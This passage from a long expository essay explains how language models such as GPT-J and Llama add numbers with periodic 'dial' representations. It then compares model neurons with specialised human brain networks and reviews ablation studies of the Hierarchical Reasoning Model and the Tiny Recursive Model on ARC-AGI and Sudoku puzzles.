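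with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. That makes nine numbers, which the fixed matrix *C* converts into a vector of the model's usual length. Each cosine and sine together give a position on a dial that takes *T* steps to go round once. On the dial with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 36 all share a position. The remaining term, *a* itself, moves steadily along a line. A point that circles while it moves forward traces a helix, like a corkscrew.

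The model adds two numbers by adding their angles on every dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name taken from an earlier account of small networks that learned to add on a clock face.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | Ends in 5 |
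| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The dial with period 100 has a different position for each number from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with period 2, neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that the model uses the dials with small periods to tell neighbouring numbers apart.

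Adding numbers by their positions along a straight line would work even less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted an almost perfect line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers up to 99 and tried using it to add. For answers up to 100, they got fewer than 20% of the sums right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0, and the procedure moves through them in order:

1. The vectors for *a* and *b* each contain a helix.
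2. A few attention units, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position in the text.
3. Layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for *a* + *b*.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into a score for each possible answer.

A formula can fit a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use it, so the researchers tried replacing the vectors. Suppose GPT-J is adding 12 and 59. They replace its vector for 12 with the one the formula gives for 36, and measure how much the score for 95 rises. On average, vectors from a helix formula raised the new answer's score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for real vectors copied from runs that contained the other number. A standard statistical summary of the vector that used as many numbers as the helix raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from GPT-J's vectors did about as much damage as removing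 the vectors altogether.

So GPT-J does use the helix for addition, but this explanation is incomplete. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division, on multiplying by 1.5 and on solving *x* − *a* = 0, so the vectors probably hold other information about numbers too. The researchers couldn't find exactly how the network combines two dials into one, though they suspect it uses something like the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. The evidence for the Clock algorithm was weakest in Llama, the most accurate of the three models, which may use additional methods.

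### A collection of rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J, Pythia and two Llama models and come to a different conclusion. They looked at individual artificial neurons, the small numerical units inside a layer, and found that many responded to simple patterns. During subtraction, for example, one neuron became active when the answer lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem was even or fell in a certain range. On this account, many unrelated rules each slightly raise the right answer's score, and together they usually make it the highest, though no single neuron computes the sum.

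The researchers could sort 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B into such types. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems its rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. Pythia also used such rules throughout its training. They built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

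They concluded that the models neither follow a proper algorithm nor simply memorise sums. A set of separate rules limits which sums a model can do, because it works only where enough of the rules agree, while an algorithm such as column addition works for any pair of numbers. The sums Llama3-8B got wrong had no fewer relevant rules than the ones it got right, but those rules gave the right answer less support.

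### The neurons that do the adding

More recent work suggests that the two accounts describe much of the same machinery. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "Which month is six months after August?" They found that the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or occasionally 114, which has the same position as 14 on every dial up to period 100.

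Most of the adding takes place in one layer, in 28 neurons out of more than 14,000. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group works out the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. The group with period 2 has just two neurons. One responds to an even number plus an odd one, and the other to two even numbers. Without them, the model gave more weight to neighbouring answers that were odd when the sum was even, or even when it was odd.

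Each of these neurons looks like one of Nikankin's rules of thumb, but together they form a system that works for any pair of small numbers, and the model reuses it for months, weekdays and hours. That favours the dial account, at least for this model, but it doesn't show that the dials do all of the computation. Feucht and colleagues had to make the signals ten times as strong as usual to control the model's answers through the dials alone. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a different task, also notes that rules of thumb and exact calculation can exist in the same model.

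The circuits researchers have traced are in much weaker models than the ones that proved theorems in 2026. A model that splits numbers into single digits also needs a way to combine the digits. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that in one such model, Gemma 2 2B, the separate digits became easier to tell apart in the later layers.

### Where the dials come from

The models learned these periods in training. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, including several that are not transformers. They even found them in a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The models converged because they all learned from human writing. Llama even adds months using periods that suit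 counting in tens, although a year has twelve months. If people counted in twelves, models would probably learn different periods.

Whether the dials became usable depended on the model's design as well as the human text it learned from. Fu and colleagues trained models of three designs on the same ten billion tokens and tested how well a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85, a newer design called Gated DeltaNet scored 78, and an older design, the LSTM, scored no better than chance. The LSTM did better once the researchers added connections that let information skip past a layer. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping only how common each number was, even the transformer fell to chance.

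### Estimating and calculating in people

Human arithmetic also combines an approximate system with an exact one. In 1999 Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught two-digit sums to people who spoke both Russian and English. Those who learned exact answers in one language were slower when tested in the other, but those who learned to estimate did equally well in both. Exact arithmetic seems to depend on language in a way that estimating does not. Pierre Pica and colleagues reported in 2004 that the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people with number words only up to about five, could judge the approximate sum of two large sets of dots about as well as French speakers. They did much worse when the answer had to be exact.

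Brain damage can separate the two systems, much as suppressing a feature does in a model. In 1991, Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient who could no longer add exactly. He accepted that 2 + 2 = 5 but rejected 2 + 2 = 9.

People use some of the same remainders. In 1984 Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford found that people reject a false sum faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse. Later experiments found that people also reject a false multiple of five faster if it doesn't end in 0 or 5.

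People combine these methods differently from Claude. In column addition, the exact method produces every digit, and people use an estimate mainly as a check. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the estimate supplies the tens digit, so it has to be accurate to within about five. People's sense of quantity is rarely that good. The English speakers who matched spools of thread while repeating a news broadcast had a typical error of about 14% of the quantity, or about 13 for a quantity of 95. Estimating from written numerals is easier than estimating from objects, but few people would trust a rough estimate for the tens digit.

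### The level at which they differ

In Marr's terms, the child and the model do the same job on different hardware and with different algorithms. The child works through the columns in order, carrying from one to the next. The model works out several incomplete descriptions of the answer at the same time, then picks the number that fits them all.

This makes addition a stricter example of multiple realizability than the birds. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro require a difference in the parts that actually produce an ability, and the model meets this requirement because dials and carries are different ways to find a sum. Bechtel and Mundale's point about detail still applies, since a loose enough description, such as "combines memorised one-digit facts with a sense of size", is true of both methods.

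Silicon doesn't explain the difference. The chip running the network does billions of additions in binary, with carries, and a person could add with dials using a protractor. The transformer design doesn't require dials either. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer only on addition, and it learned to handle each digit in its own parallel stream, which is closer to the school method. People also use different algorithms, such as the mental abacus. The choice of algorithm seems to depend mostly on network design, training and the need to answer in one pass, all of which could change while the chips stayed the same.

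### Different methods, different mistakes

When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, that number was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. The dials offer a better explanation for these errors than forgetting to carry, which is how a child might get 85 instead of 95. On the dials with periods 2, 5 and 10, the numbers 85, 95 and 105 share a position, so only the largest dial and the line separate them. If GPT-J were forgetting to carry, the answers that were ten too low would come mainly from problems where the last digits add up to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such tendency. GPT-J also favoured smaller answers in general, which would explain why more of its mistakes were too low.

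*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues on ten-digit addition. In that account, a model works out how close the digits to the right come to producing a carry, and a little noise can push this value across the threshold. In 4,995 + 3,004, for example, the last three digits add up to 999, just short of the 1,000 needed for a carry, so a model of this kind could easily answer 8,999 instead of 7,999. A child would find this sum easy, because no column reaches ten, but would find 4,567 + 3,876 harder, because three columns produce a carry.

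Llama's mistakes with months are also unlike a person's. It sometimes fails on questions such as which month is two months after December. In many cases, it adds correctly but fails to convert the total into a month. When asked which month is twenty months after October, it can correctly compute 10 + 20 = 30 and still give the wrong month. A person who got to 30 would probably subtract 12 twice and arrive at June.

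But models also differ in the mistakes they make. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models nearly 17,000 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong answers were usually close in size to the right ones. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7% of the time. Chance would give about 44%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. Models from the Llama and Gemma families matched parity no more often than chance, though they got so few problems right that they may have been guessing. All five models can run on the same chip, so these differences must come from their design, their training or the way they split numbers into tokens.

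## Language models compared with the specialised regions of the human brain

Claude and a schoolchild add numbers differently, but a model and a brain could still divide their work in similar ways. People use different parts of the cortex for language, for mathematics and for thinking about other people. Engineers don't build these divisions into an ordinary language model. If similar divisions form during training anyway, they may be useful to any system that does the same range of work, whatever it is made of.

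### Networks for language and reasoning

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network by scanning people while they read sentences and while they read lists of made-up words. Certain areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side, respond much more strongly to the sentences. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence that these areas are used for little besides language. They hardly respond to music or arithmetic, and people with damage confined to them can lose their language but still do mathematics, reason, and work out what others are thinking. Researchers have found such a network in speakers of 45 languages from 12 families.

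Reasoning seems to use at least three other networks, described in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The multiple demand network handles mathematics, logic and computer code. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what someone else believes, wants or feels. A third network helps people predict how objects will behave, such as whether a stack of blocks will fall. Almost every healthy adult has the same broad arrangement of networks, so scientists can't easily tell from studying people alone whether intelligence requires it.

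### Predicting brain activity from a model

The first comparisons gave a person and a language model the same text. The person reads or hears it in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. The researchers also run the text through the model and save the vectors from one of its layers. They then fit a formula that predicts the activity *y* of a single voxel from the numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on in the model's vector:

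predicted *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The researchers choose the weights *w* separately for each voxel. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that many of these studies use, has vectors of 1,600 numbers, while an experiment may include only a few hundred sentences. With more weights than sentences, the formula could fit any recording perfectly, even pure noise. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty for large weights and test the formula on text that they did not use to fit it. The model's score is typically the correlation between the predicted and measured activity for that text.

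Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain would not reach a correlation of 1. To estimate the highest achievable score, researchers predict one person's brain activity from other people's. If predictions from other people's brain activity reach a correlation of 0.4 and the language model's reach 0.2, the model's adjusted score is 50%.

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL did best, and in one set it accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could have explained. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. Even transformers with random weights, which had not learned anything, did surprisingly well. The researchers concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands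 language, and that the transformer design itself might be somewhat like the brain. If so, engineers arrived at a method close to the brain's without trying to copy it.

### A baseline that ignores the words

These results depended heavily on how the researchers divided the text. Brain activity at any moment resembles the activity a few seconds earlier, partly for reasons unrelated to what the person is reading. Schrimpf's team randomly assigned sentences to either fitting or testing the formula, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used for fitting.

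In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a baseline that contained only information about which sentences were close together, and none about the words. On the main set of recordings, from people reading short passages, this baseline predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did. It also accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one of the set's two experiments and 63% in the other.

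The researchers then tested the formula only on whole passages that it had never seen, which makes this baseline useless. GPT-2 XL still explained some of the raw variation in brain activity, but only 3 to 4%. Sentence length, the sentence's position in the passage, and a fixed vector for each word together accounted for 81% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 90% in the other. A word's fixed vector is the same in every context, so it can't distinguish a computer mouse from the animal. GPT-2 XL's ability to interpret words in context therefore contributed little to its score.

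Sentence length and position alone accounted for almost everything that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained about brain responses. The program gives the network each token's position before any learning, so an untrained network can pass this information on without resembling a brain in any interesting way.

In a larger follow-up, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found that the link between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity also depended on the method. With properly separated test passages, the link disappeared once they left out the models with fixed word vectors. But they say their work is not a blanket criticism of the field, and only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings had shuffled its test data. A neuroscientist who reviewed an earlier version points out in *Open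 reviews* (2025) that the three sets of recordings came from only ten, five and five people, and that a study with scans of 100 people did find the link.

Language models therefore seem able to predict some brain activity, but this doesn't mean they work the way a brain does. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth suggest instead that models and brains have both learned features of language that are useful for many purposes. Similarly, a thesaurus and a person's memory both link "dog" more closely to "wolf" than to "spoon", though they work differently.

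### The match with the brain stops improving early

Following models through training shows more clearly what they share with the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues took eight Pythia models of different sizes, each saved at 34 points in training, compared them with five sets of brain recordings, and tested them on entirely new stories or topics. The models' scores hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off, although training continued to about 300 billion.

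The models' grammar improved at about the same time as their match with the language network, but their knowledge of the world and their reasoning kept improving long after that match had levelled off. One would expect this if the language network deals mainly with language and most reasoning happens in other areas. The researchers compared the models only with the language network, so the models' reasoning may have become more like the activity of other regions or developed in a way that has no close counterpart in the brain.

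The models also became less like human readers in one respect. Early in training, the words that a model predicted poorly tended to be the ones that people read slowly. This relationship weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word.

More recent studies support the view that the match is real but not very informative. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found a match in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But brain scores did not vary across a model's layers with how surprising the words were or how compactly each layer stored information. This counts against the idea that the match comes from a shared method of prediction. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found that the match was strongest in the middle layers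 of three models, both when people spoke and when they listened. Feghhi and colleagues had also found that the middle layers of GPT-2 XL matched best, but only after they stopped shuffling the sentences.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much stricter standard. To pass, a model had to predict brain activity better than several controls, such as random features, and meet three further conditions, including resembling the patterns that brains share with one another. None of 146 comparisons passed. Repeated recordings from the same brains passed some of the tests, so the method can detect a real similarity. However, even before Jia applied the controls, only 35 of the models' 414 predictions correlated positively with brain activity. Other studies find positive correlations easily, so Jia's data or features may have been unusually weak.

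According to *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to produce sentences that would strongly activate people's language networks, and others that would suppress them. Both kinds had the intended effect, so the model's predictions are good enough to control brain activity to some extent. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models that researchers had deliberately made less similar to brain recordings. These models did worse on language tasks, and the paper concludes that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. But if the match depends largely on information about words, a model that loses the match will probably lose some of that information too. That loss alone could make it do worse, even if nothing specifically brain-like is necessary.

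### Forty-six tasks in six models

A model could also resemble the brain in how it divides up its work. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) looked for language neurons in models using a method from neuroscience that compares responses to two kinds of text. Those neurons were important for language tasks, but Han and colleagues report that the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. They therefore started from the tasks and looked for the artificial neurons that contributed most to each one.

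The 46 tasks came from four domains: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. The six models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. On average, the models did about equally well in all four domains.

Each task consisted of pairs of slightly different prompts with different answers. In a language task, "the actresses" needs the verb "stand" and "the actress" needs "stands". In a social task, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the task is to state how Ali feels. In a physical task, someone points a flashlight at charcoal or a shiny knife, and the task is to state whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light.

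The researchers used a method called attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. They computed

(activity on the first prompt − activity on the second prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 when Ali wins and 1 when Ali loses, and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is then (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and affects the answer. The score approximates the effect of swapping in the neuron's activity from the other prompt. Making that swap for each of more than a million neurons would take far longer.

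For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If 2,000 neurons were selected for each task, two tasks would share about 457 neurons within a domain and 117 across domains.

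The domains are only partly separate. Two random lists would share only about two neurons, so even tasks in different domains share many more neurons than chance would produce. The separation is also weaker when the researchers include less important neurons. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

### Interfering with the neurons

To check that the selected neurons mattered, Han and colleagues took the most important neurons for one task, gave the model a different task, and set those neurons to the values they would have had on the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

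| Domain of the selected neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies about two thirds of the within-domain pairs because it has so many tasks. If all four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was too small to be statistically reliable, so the evidence for a separate set of social neurons is weaker than it appears from the overall figures.

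This kind of interference is also harsher than disabling a neuron, since it supplies information that points to the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons in one model to zero or to their average activity, accuracy within a domain fell by only 1.5 to 8.5 points, though this was still more than the loss across domains. The model still worked fairly well without these few neurons, perhaps because others carry similar information.

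In one example, the researchers asked a Qwen model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off the 5% of its neurons most important for language, it still correctly predicted that the heated band would pull back more weakly, but its grammar suffered. When they instead switched off the 5% most important for physical reasoning, it wrote grammatical sentences that got the physics wrong. This is only one example, but the first result resembles what happens in people with damage to the language network, who can still reason.

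When a computer sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlap between their neurons, its groups largely agreed with the researchers' domains, scoring 0.78 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sorting the tasks by the meaning of their prompts scored at most 0.39, so the division into domains did not come simply from the wording of the prompts.

The researchers repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). It did well on the language tasks but could hardly do the reasoning tasks, usually preferring the same answer to both prompts in a pair. Its neurons showed a division between language and everything else, but not the finer divisions between formal, physical and social reasoning. So the prompts alone don't produce these finer divisions in a model that can't solve the tasks. But GPT-2 is also much smaller and had much less training, so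 the comparison can't show whether specialisation makes a model capable or just develops alongside its abilities.

### Specialisation without an energy bill

One possible reason brains have specialised regions is that they save energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and active neurons use a lot of it. If each kind of task has its own neurons, most of the others can stay inactive. An animal that needs less food has an advantage, so evolution could have favoured specialised regions even if they did nothing to improve thinking.

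The need to save energy cannot explain specialisation in the six models. A chip performs the same multiplications for an artificial neuron whether its activity is high or close to zero, and nothing in the training penalises a model for having many active neurons. Since the models became specialised anyway, specialisation does not require a need to save energy. That need may still have contributed to specialisation in brains, because the same feature can have different causes in different systems.

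Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. To predict a word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to follow the grammar, work out a suspect's motive and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up. Training could also cause interference. Correcting a mistake about bullets changes the weights, and if the same neurons are used to work out motives, the correction could make the model worse at reasoning about people.

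They did not test this explanation directly, but they cite earlier work that fits it. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained simple recurrent networks, a different design from the transformer, on many tasks and found groups of neurons that were active in only one task. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained an image network to recognise both faces and objects, and it developed largely separate parts for the two. Neither kind of network had to save energy, and neither learned from large amounts of human writing.

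### Is it a general principle?

Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation may be a general principle of how intelligent systems organise themselves. Finding specialisation in both language models and brains is weaker evidence for such a principle than it would be if the two had developed as independently as the wings of bats and birds.

The researchers took the four domains from neuroscience and then chose tasks to fit them. They acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks in a brain scanner, so it is a reasonable guess that people would use the expected network for each. The program that sorted the tasks was not given the domains, but it could sort only the tasks the researchers chose, and it had to make four groups. Tasks about music, cooking or law might have revealed other divisions that don't correspond to any known brain network. The study therefore shows that the models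 have divisions like these four, but not that these are their main ones.

The training text is a greater difficulty, since people with specialised brains wrote it. They tend to write about feelings in novels, materials in manuals and calculations in textbooks, so a model could pick up some of the divisions from the way human writing is organised. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the similarity between models and brain recordings appears only in models trained on human language. That result concerns the prediction of brain activity, but it shows how much a resemblance to the brain can depend on the training data. Human text alone is not enough to produce the finer divisions, since GPT-2 learned from it and lacks them, but the stronger models learned from far more of it.

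The six models are all transformers that learned from broadly similar text with similar methods, so they are not independent cases. Finding the same divisions in all six makes a fluke unlikely, but as evidence of convergence they count for little more than one case. The recurrent and image networks are more useful because their designs and training data were different. They support the general idea that a network with several tasks tends to specialise, but they don't show that it will develop the particular divisions found in people.

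Even true convergence would not prove that intelligence requires specialisation, because a feature can be easy to learn or helpful without being essential. The interference experiments show that these models use specialised neurons, but another model might solve the same problems with neurons that serve every domain. Han and colleagues mention a model designed to have brain-like specialised parts. It kept its reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer, which suggests that specialisation does no harm but not that it is necessary. How far language and reasoning need to be separate is still an open question, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers.

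### Half a brain and the same networks

Some large-scale features of the brain are not essential to intelligence. Most people process language mainly on the left side, but some do so on the right and speak just as well. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by removing or disconnecting an entire hemisphere (hemispherectomy). Han and colleagues note that people who have this operation early in life can develop close to normal cognitive abilities.

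Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood and functioned well. The remaining hemisphere had the usual networks. Connections within each network were about as strong as in other people, but those between networks were stronger. The same broad organisation can therefore develop in about half the tissue, at least when the brain is young enough to adapt.

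These six people are not typical. Many patients have lasting difficulties with language or learning, and the operation usually leaves weakness on one side of the body and blindness in half of the visual field. An adult who suddenly loses the left hemisphere usually loses most of their language. In children, disease has often damaged the hemisphere before surgeons remove it, so the other hemisphere may already have taken over some of its work. Still, the successful cases show that a person can have good general ability with only one hemisphere and less cortex than usual.

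The people in these cases still had specialised networks, so the cases don't show that intelligence can do without them. In a language model, the divisions don't correspond to separate places, because most of the important neurons for all four domains are in the same middle and later layers. An engineer could also rearrange the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, without changing anything the model writes. If models and brains do share this organisation, they share the division of labour but not its spatial layout.

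If further work shows that every capable system needs such a division of labour, intelligence would depend on large-scale organisation but not on biological neurons. That would fit the middle claim well, because the division of labour is part of cognitive architecture. But it would limit multiple realizability. A brain and a transformer with the same divisions would be somewhat like Shapiro's steel and aluminium corkscrews, which differ in material but work in the same way. The brain and the transformer could still differ in finer detail. For example, a model's neurons for formal reasoning may add numbers using dial-like representations, whereas a person carries the 1.

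If a system could do all 46 tasks as well as these models without such divisions among its neurons, it would show that this organisation is unnecessary too. Researchers could look for such a system by training models to share their neurons as evenly as possible between tasks and measuring how much ability the models lose.

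## A puzzle-solving network modelled on the brain

Researchers can test a brain-like feature most directly when engineers have built it into a system, because they can remove it and measure how performance changes. This test is called an ablation. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published a small network modelled on the brain that did surprisingly well on puzzles meant to measure intelligence. Within four months, several other researchers had tested the design by removing parts of it.

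### Puzzles with a hidden rule

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each shows two or three pairs of grids of coloured squares. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The solver gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce the right output, which can be as large as 30 by 30 squares. People can usually work out the rule from a few simple ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

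ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is harder. Its rules often combine several steps or depend on context, so that a shape's colour might determine which way it moves. People can still solve these puzzles, but only in a limited sense. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that at least two people, out of nine or ten on average, had solved at least part of each puzzle. In mid-2025, the language model o3-mini-high scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. AI systems have since overtaken people on ARC-AGI-2, as the post's title indicates.

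### Two modules at two speeds

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a network with 27 million weights, about 25,000 times fewer than the language model DeepSeek-R1. The network's design drew on three ideas from neuroscience. Higher regions of the cortex guide lower ones. Different regions work at different speeds, which the researchers linked to slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100). Feedback connections let the brain refine its first impressions.

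The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, has two modules, each a small transformer with its own state, a set of vectors that it keeps updating:

fast state ← *F*(fast state + slow state + puzzle)

slow state ← *S*(slow state + fast state)

The fast module, *F*, runs twice, then the slow module, *S*, runs once, and this cycle repeats once. After these six updates, the network produces its answer from the slow module's state. Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as doing abstract planning and the fast one as working out the details.

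An outer loop then feeds both states back in and repeats the process, for up to 16 rounds in total, so the network can improve its answer. In training, it receives a correction after every round. Each module has four layers, so a puzzle can pass through 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers in a row, though the network stores only eight. This depth helps with problems like Sudoku, in which one deduction depends on another.

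Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the brains of mice. They used the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², to measure how many independent directions a module's activity varies in, where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Activity that varies equally in 100 directions has a ratio of 100. After training on Sudoku, the slow module had a ratio of 90 and the fast one 30. In mice, higher areas of the cortex also have larger ratios than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25. The two modules of an untrained HRM had about the same ratio, so the difference came from learning. But the researchers call this evidence correlational, and they say in a footnote that the modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

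HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, widely reported as 41%, and 5% on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1. This comparison can't separate the effect of HRM's two modules from that of its repeated rounds, because the transformer lacked both.

### ARC Prize takes the network apart

That August, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles, published its own tests of HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first checked the scores on puzzles that are not available online. HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small network, and 2% of 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which it considered no meaningful progress. The fall from 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 32% is not very suspicious, because the hidden puzzles may be harder, and with only 100 of them,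 luck can easily move a score by five points.

The testers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. The two performed equally with a single round. HRM took the lead with more rounds, but the lead shrank as the number of rounds grew further. HRM also did more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of its lead.

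The outer loop mattered far more. Letting the network refine its answer once raised its score by 13 points, and it scored twice as high with eight rounds as with one. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

HRM had trained on examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 it was later tested on. This was within the rules, because the training data left out the answers to the test grids. When the testers trained it only on the examples from those 400, it still scored 31%, so training on the other puzzles had helped it fairly little on these. During the test, HRM receives the new grid and a label identifying the puzzle, but not the puzzle's examples. It therefore has to learn during training which rule goes with which label, and it can't attempt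 a puzzle whose label wasn't in the training data.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found much the same on Sudoku when they removed the slow module and doubled the layers in the fast one. The simpler network did as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. (Tomaso Poggio had worked with David Marr on the idea of levels in the 1970s.)

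### A smaller network without the biology

In *Less is More* (October 2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped the biological rationale. She objected that HRM's developers had relied on arguments about the brain without showing which parts of the network helped. She proposed a plainer description, in which the slow state is the current answer and the fast state is the working that led to it. A network needs both for the same reason that a person doing a hard Sudoku needs the half-filled grid and some notes in the margin.

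Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, uses one network of two layers for both jobs. It updates the working six times, then the answer once, and repeats. With 7 million weights, it scored 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with HRM's 40% and 5% on the same puzzles. HRM's scores on the hidden puzzles are not a fair comparison. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the work won first place among that year's papers.

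Jolicoeur-Martineau ran the ablations on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of puzzles so hard that a good solving program has to guess and backtrack 22 times per puzzle on average. The networks trained on 1,000 of these puzzles, with many reshuffled copies of each, and were then tested on about 423,000 new ones. A solution counted only if every square was right.

| Network | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
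| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| TRM without averaging its weights over training | 79.9% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for learning | 56.5% |

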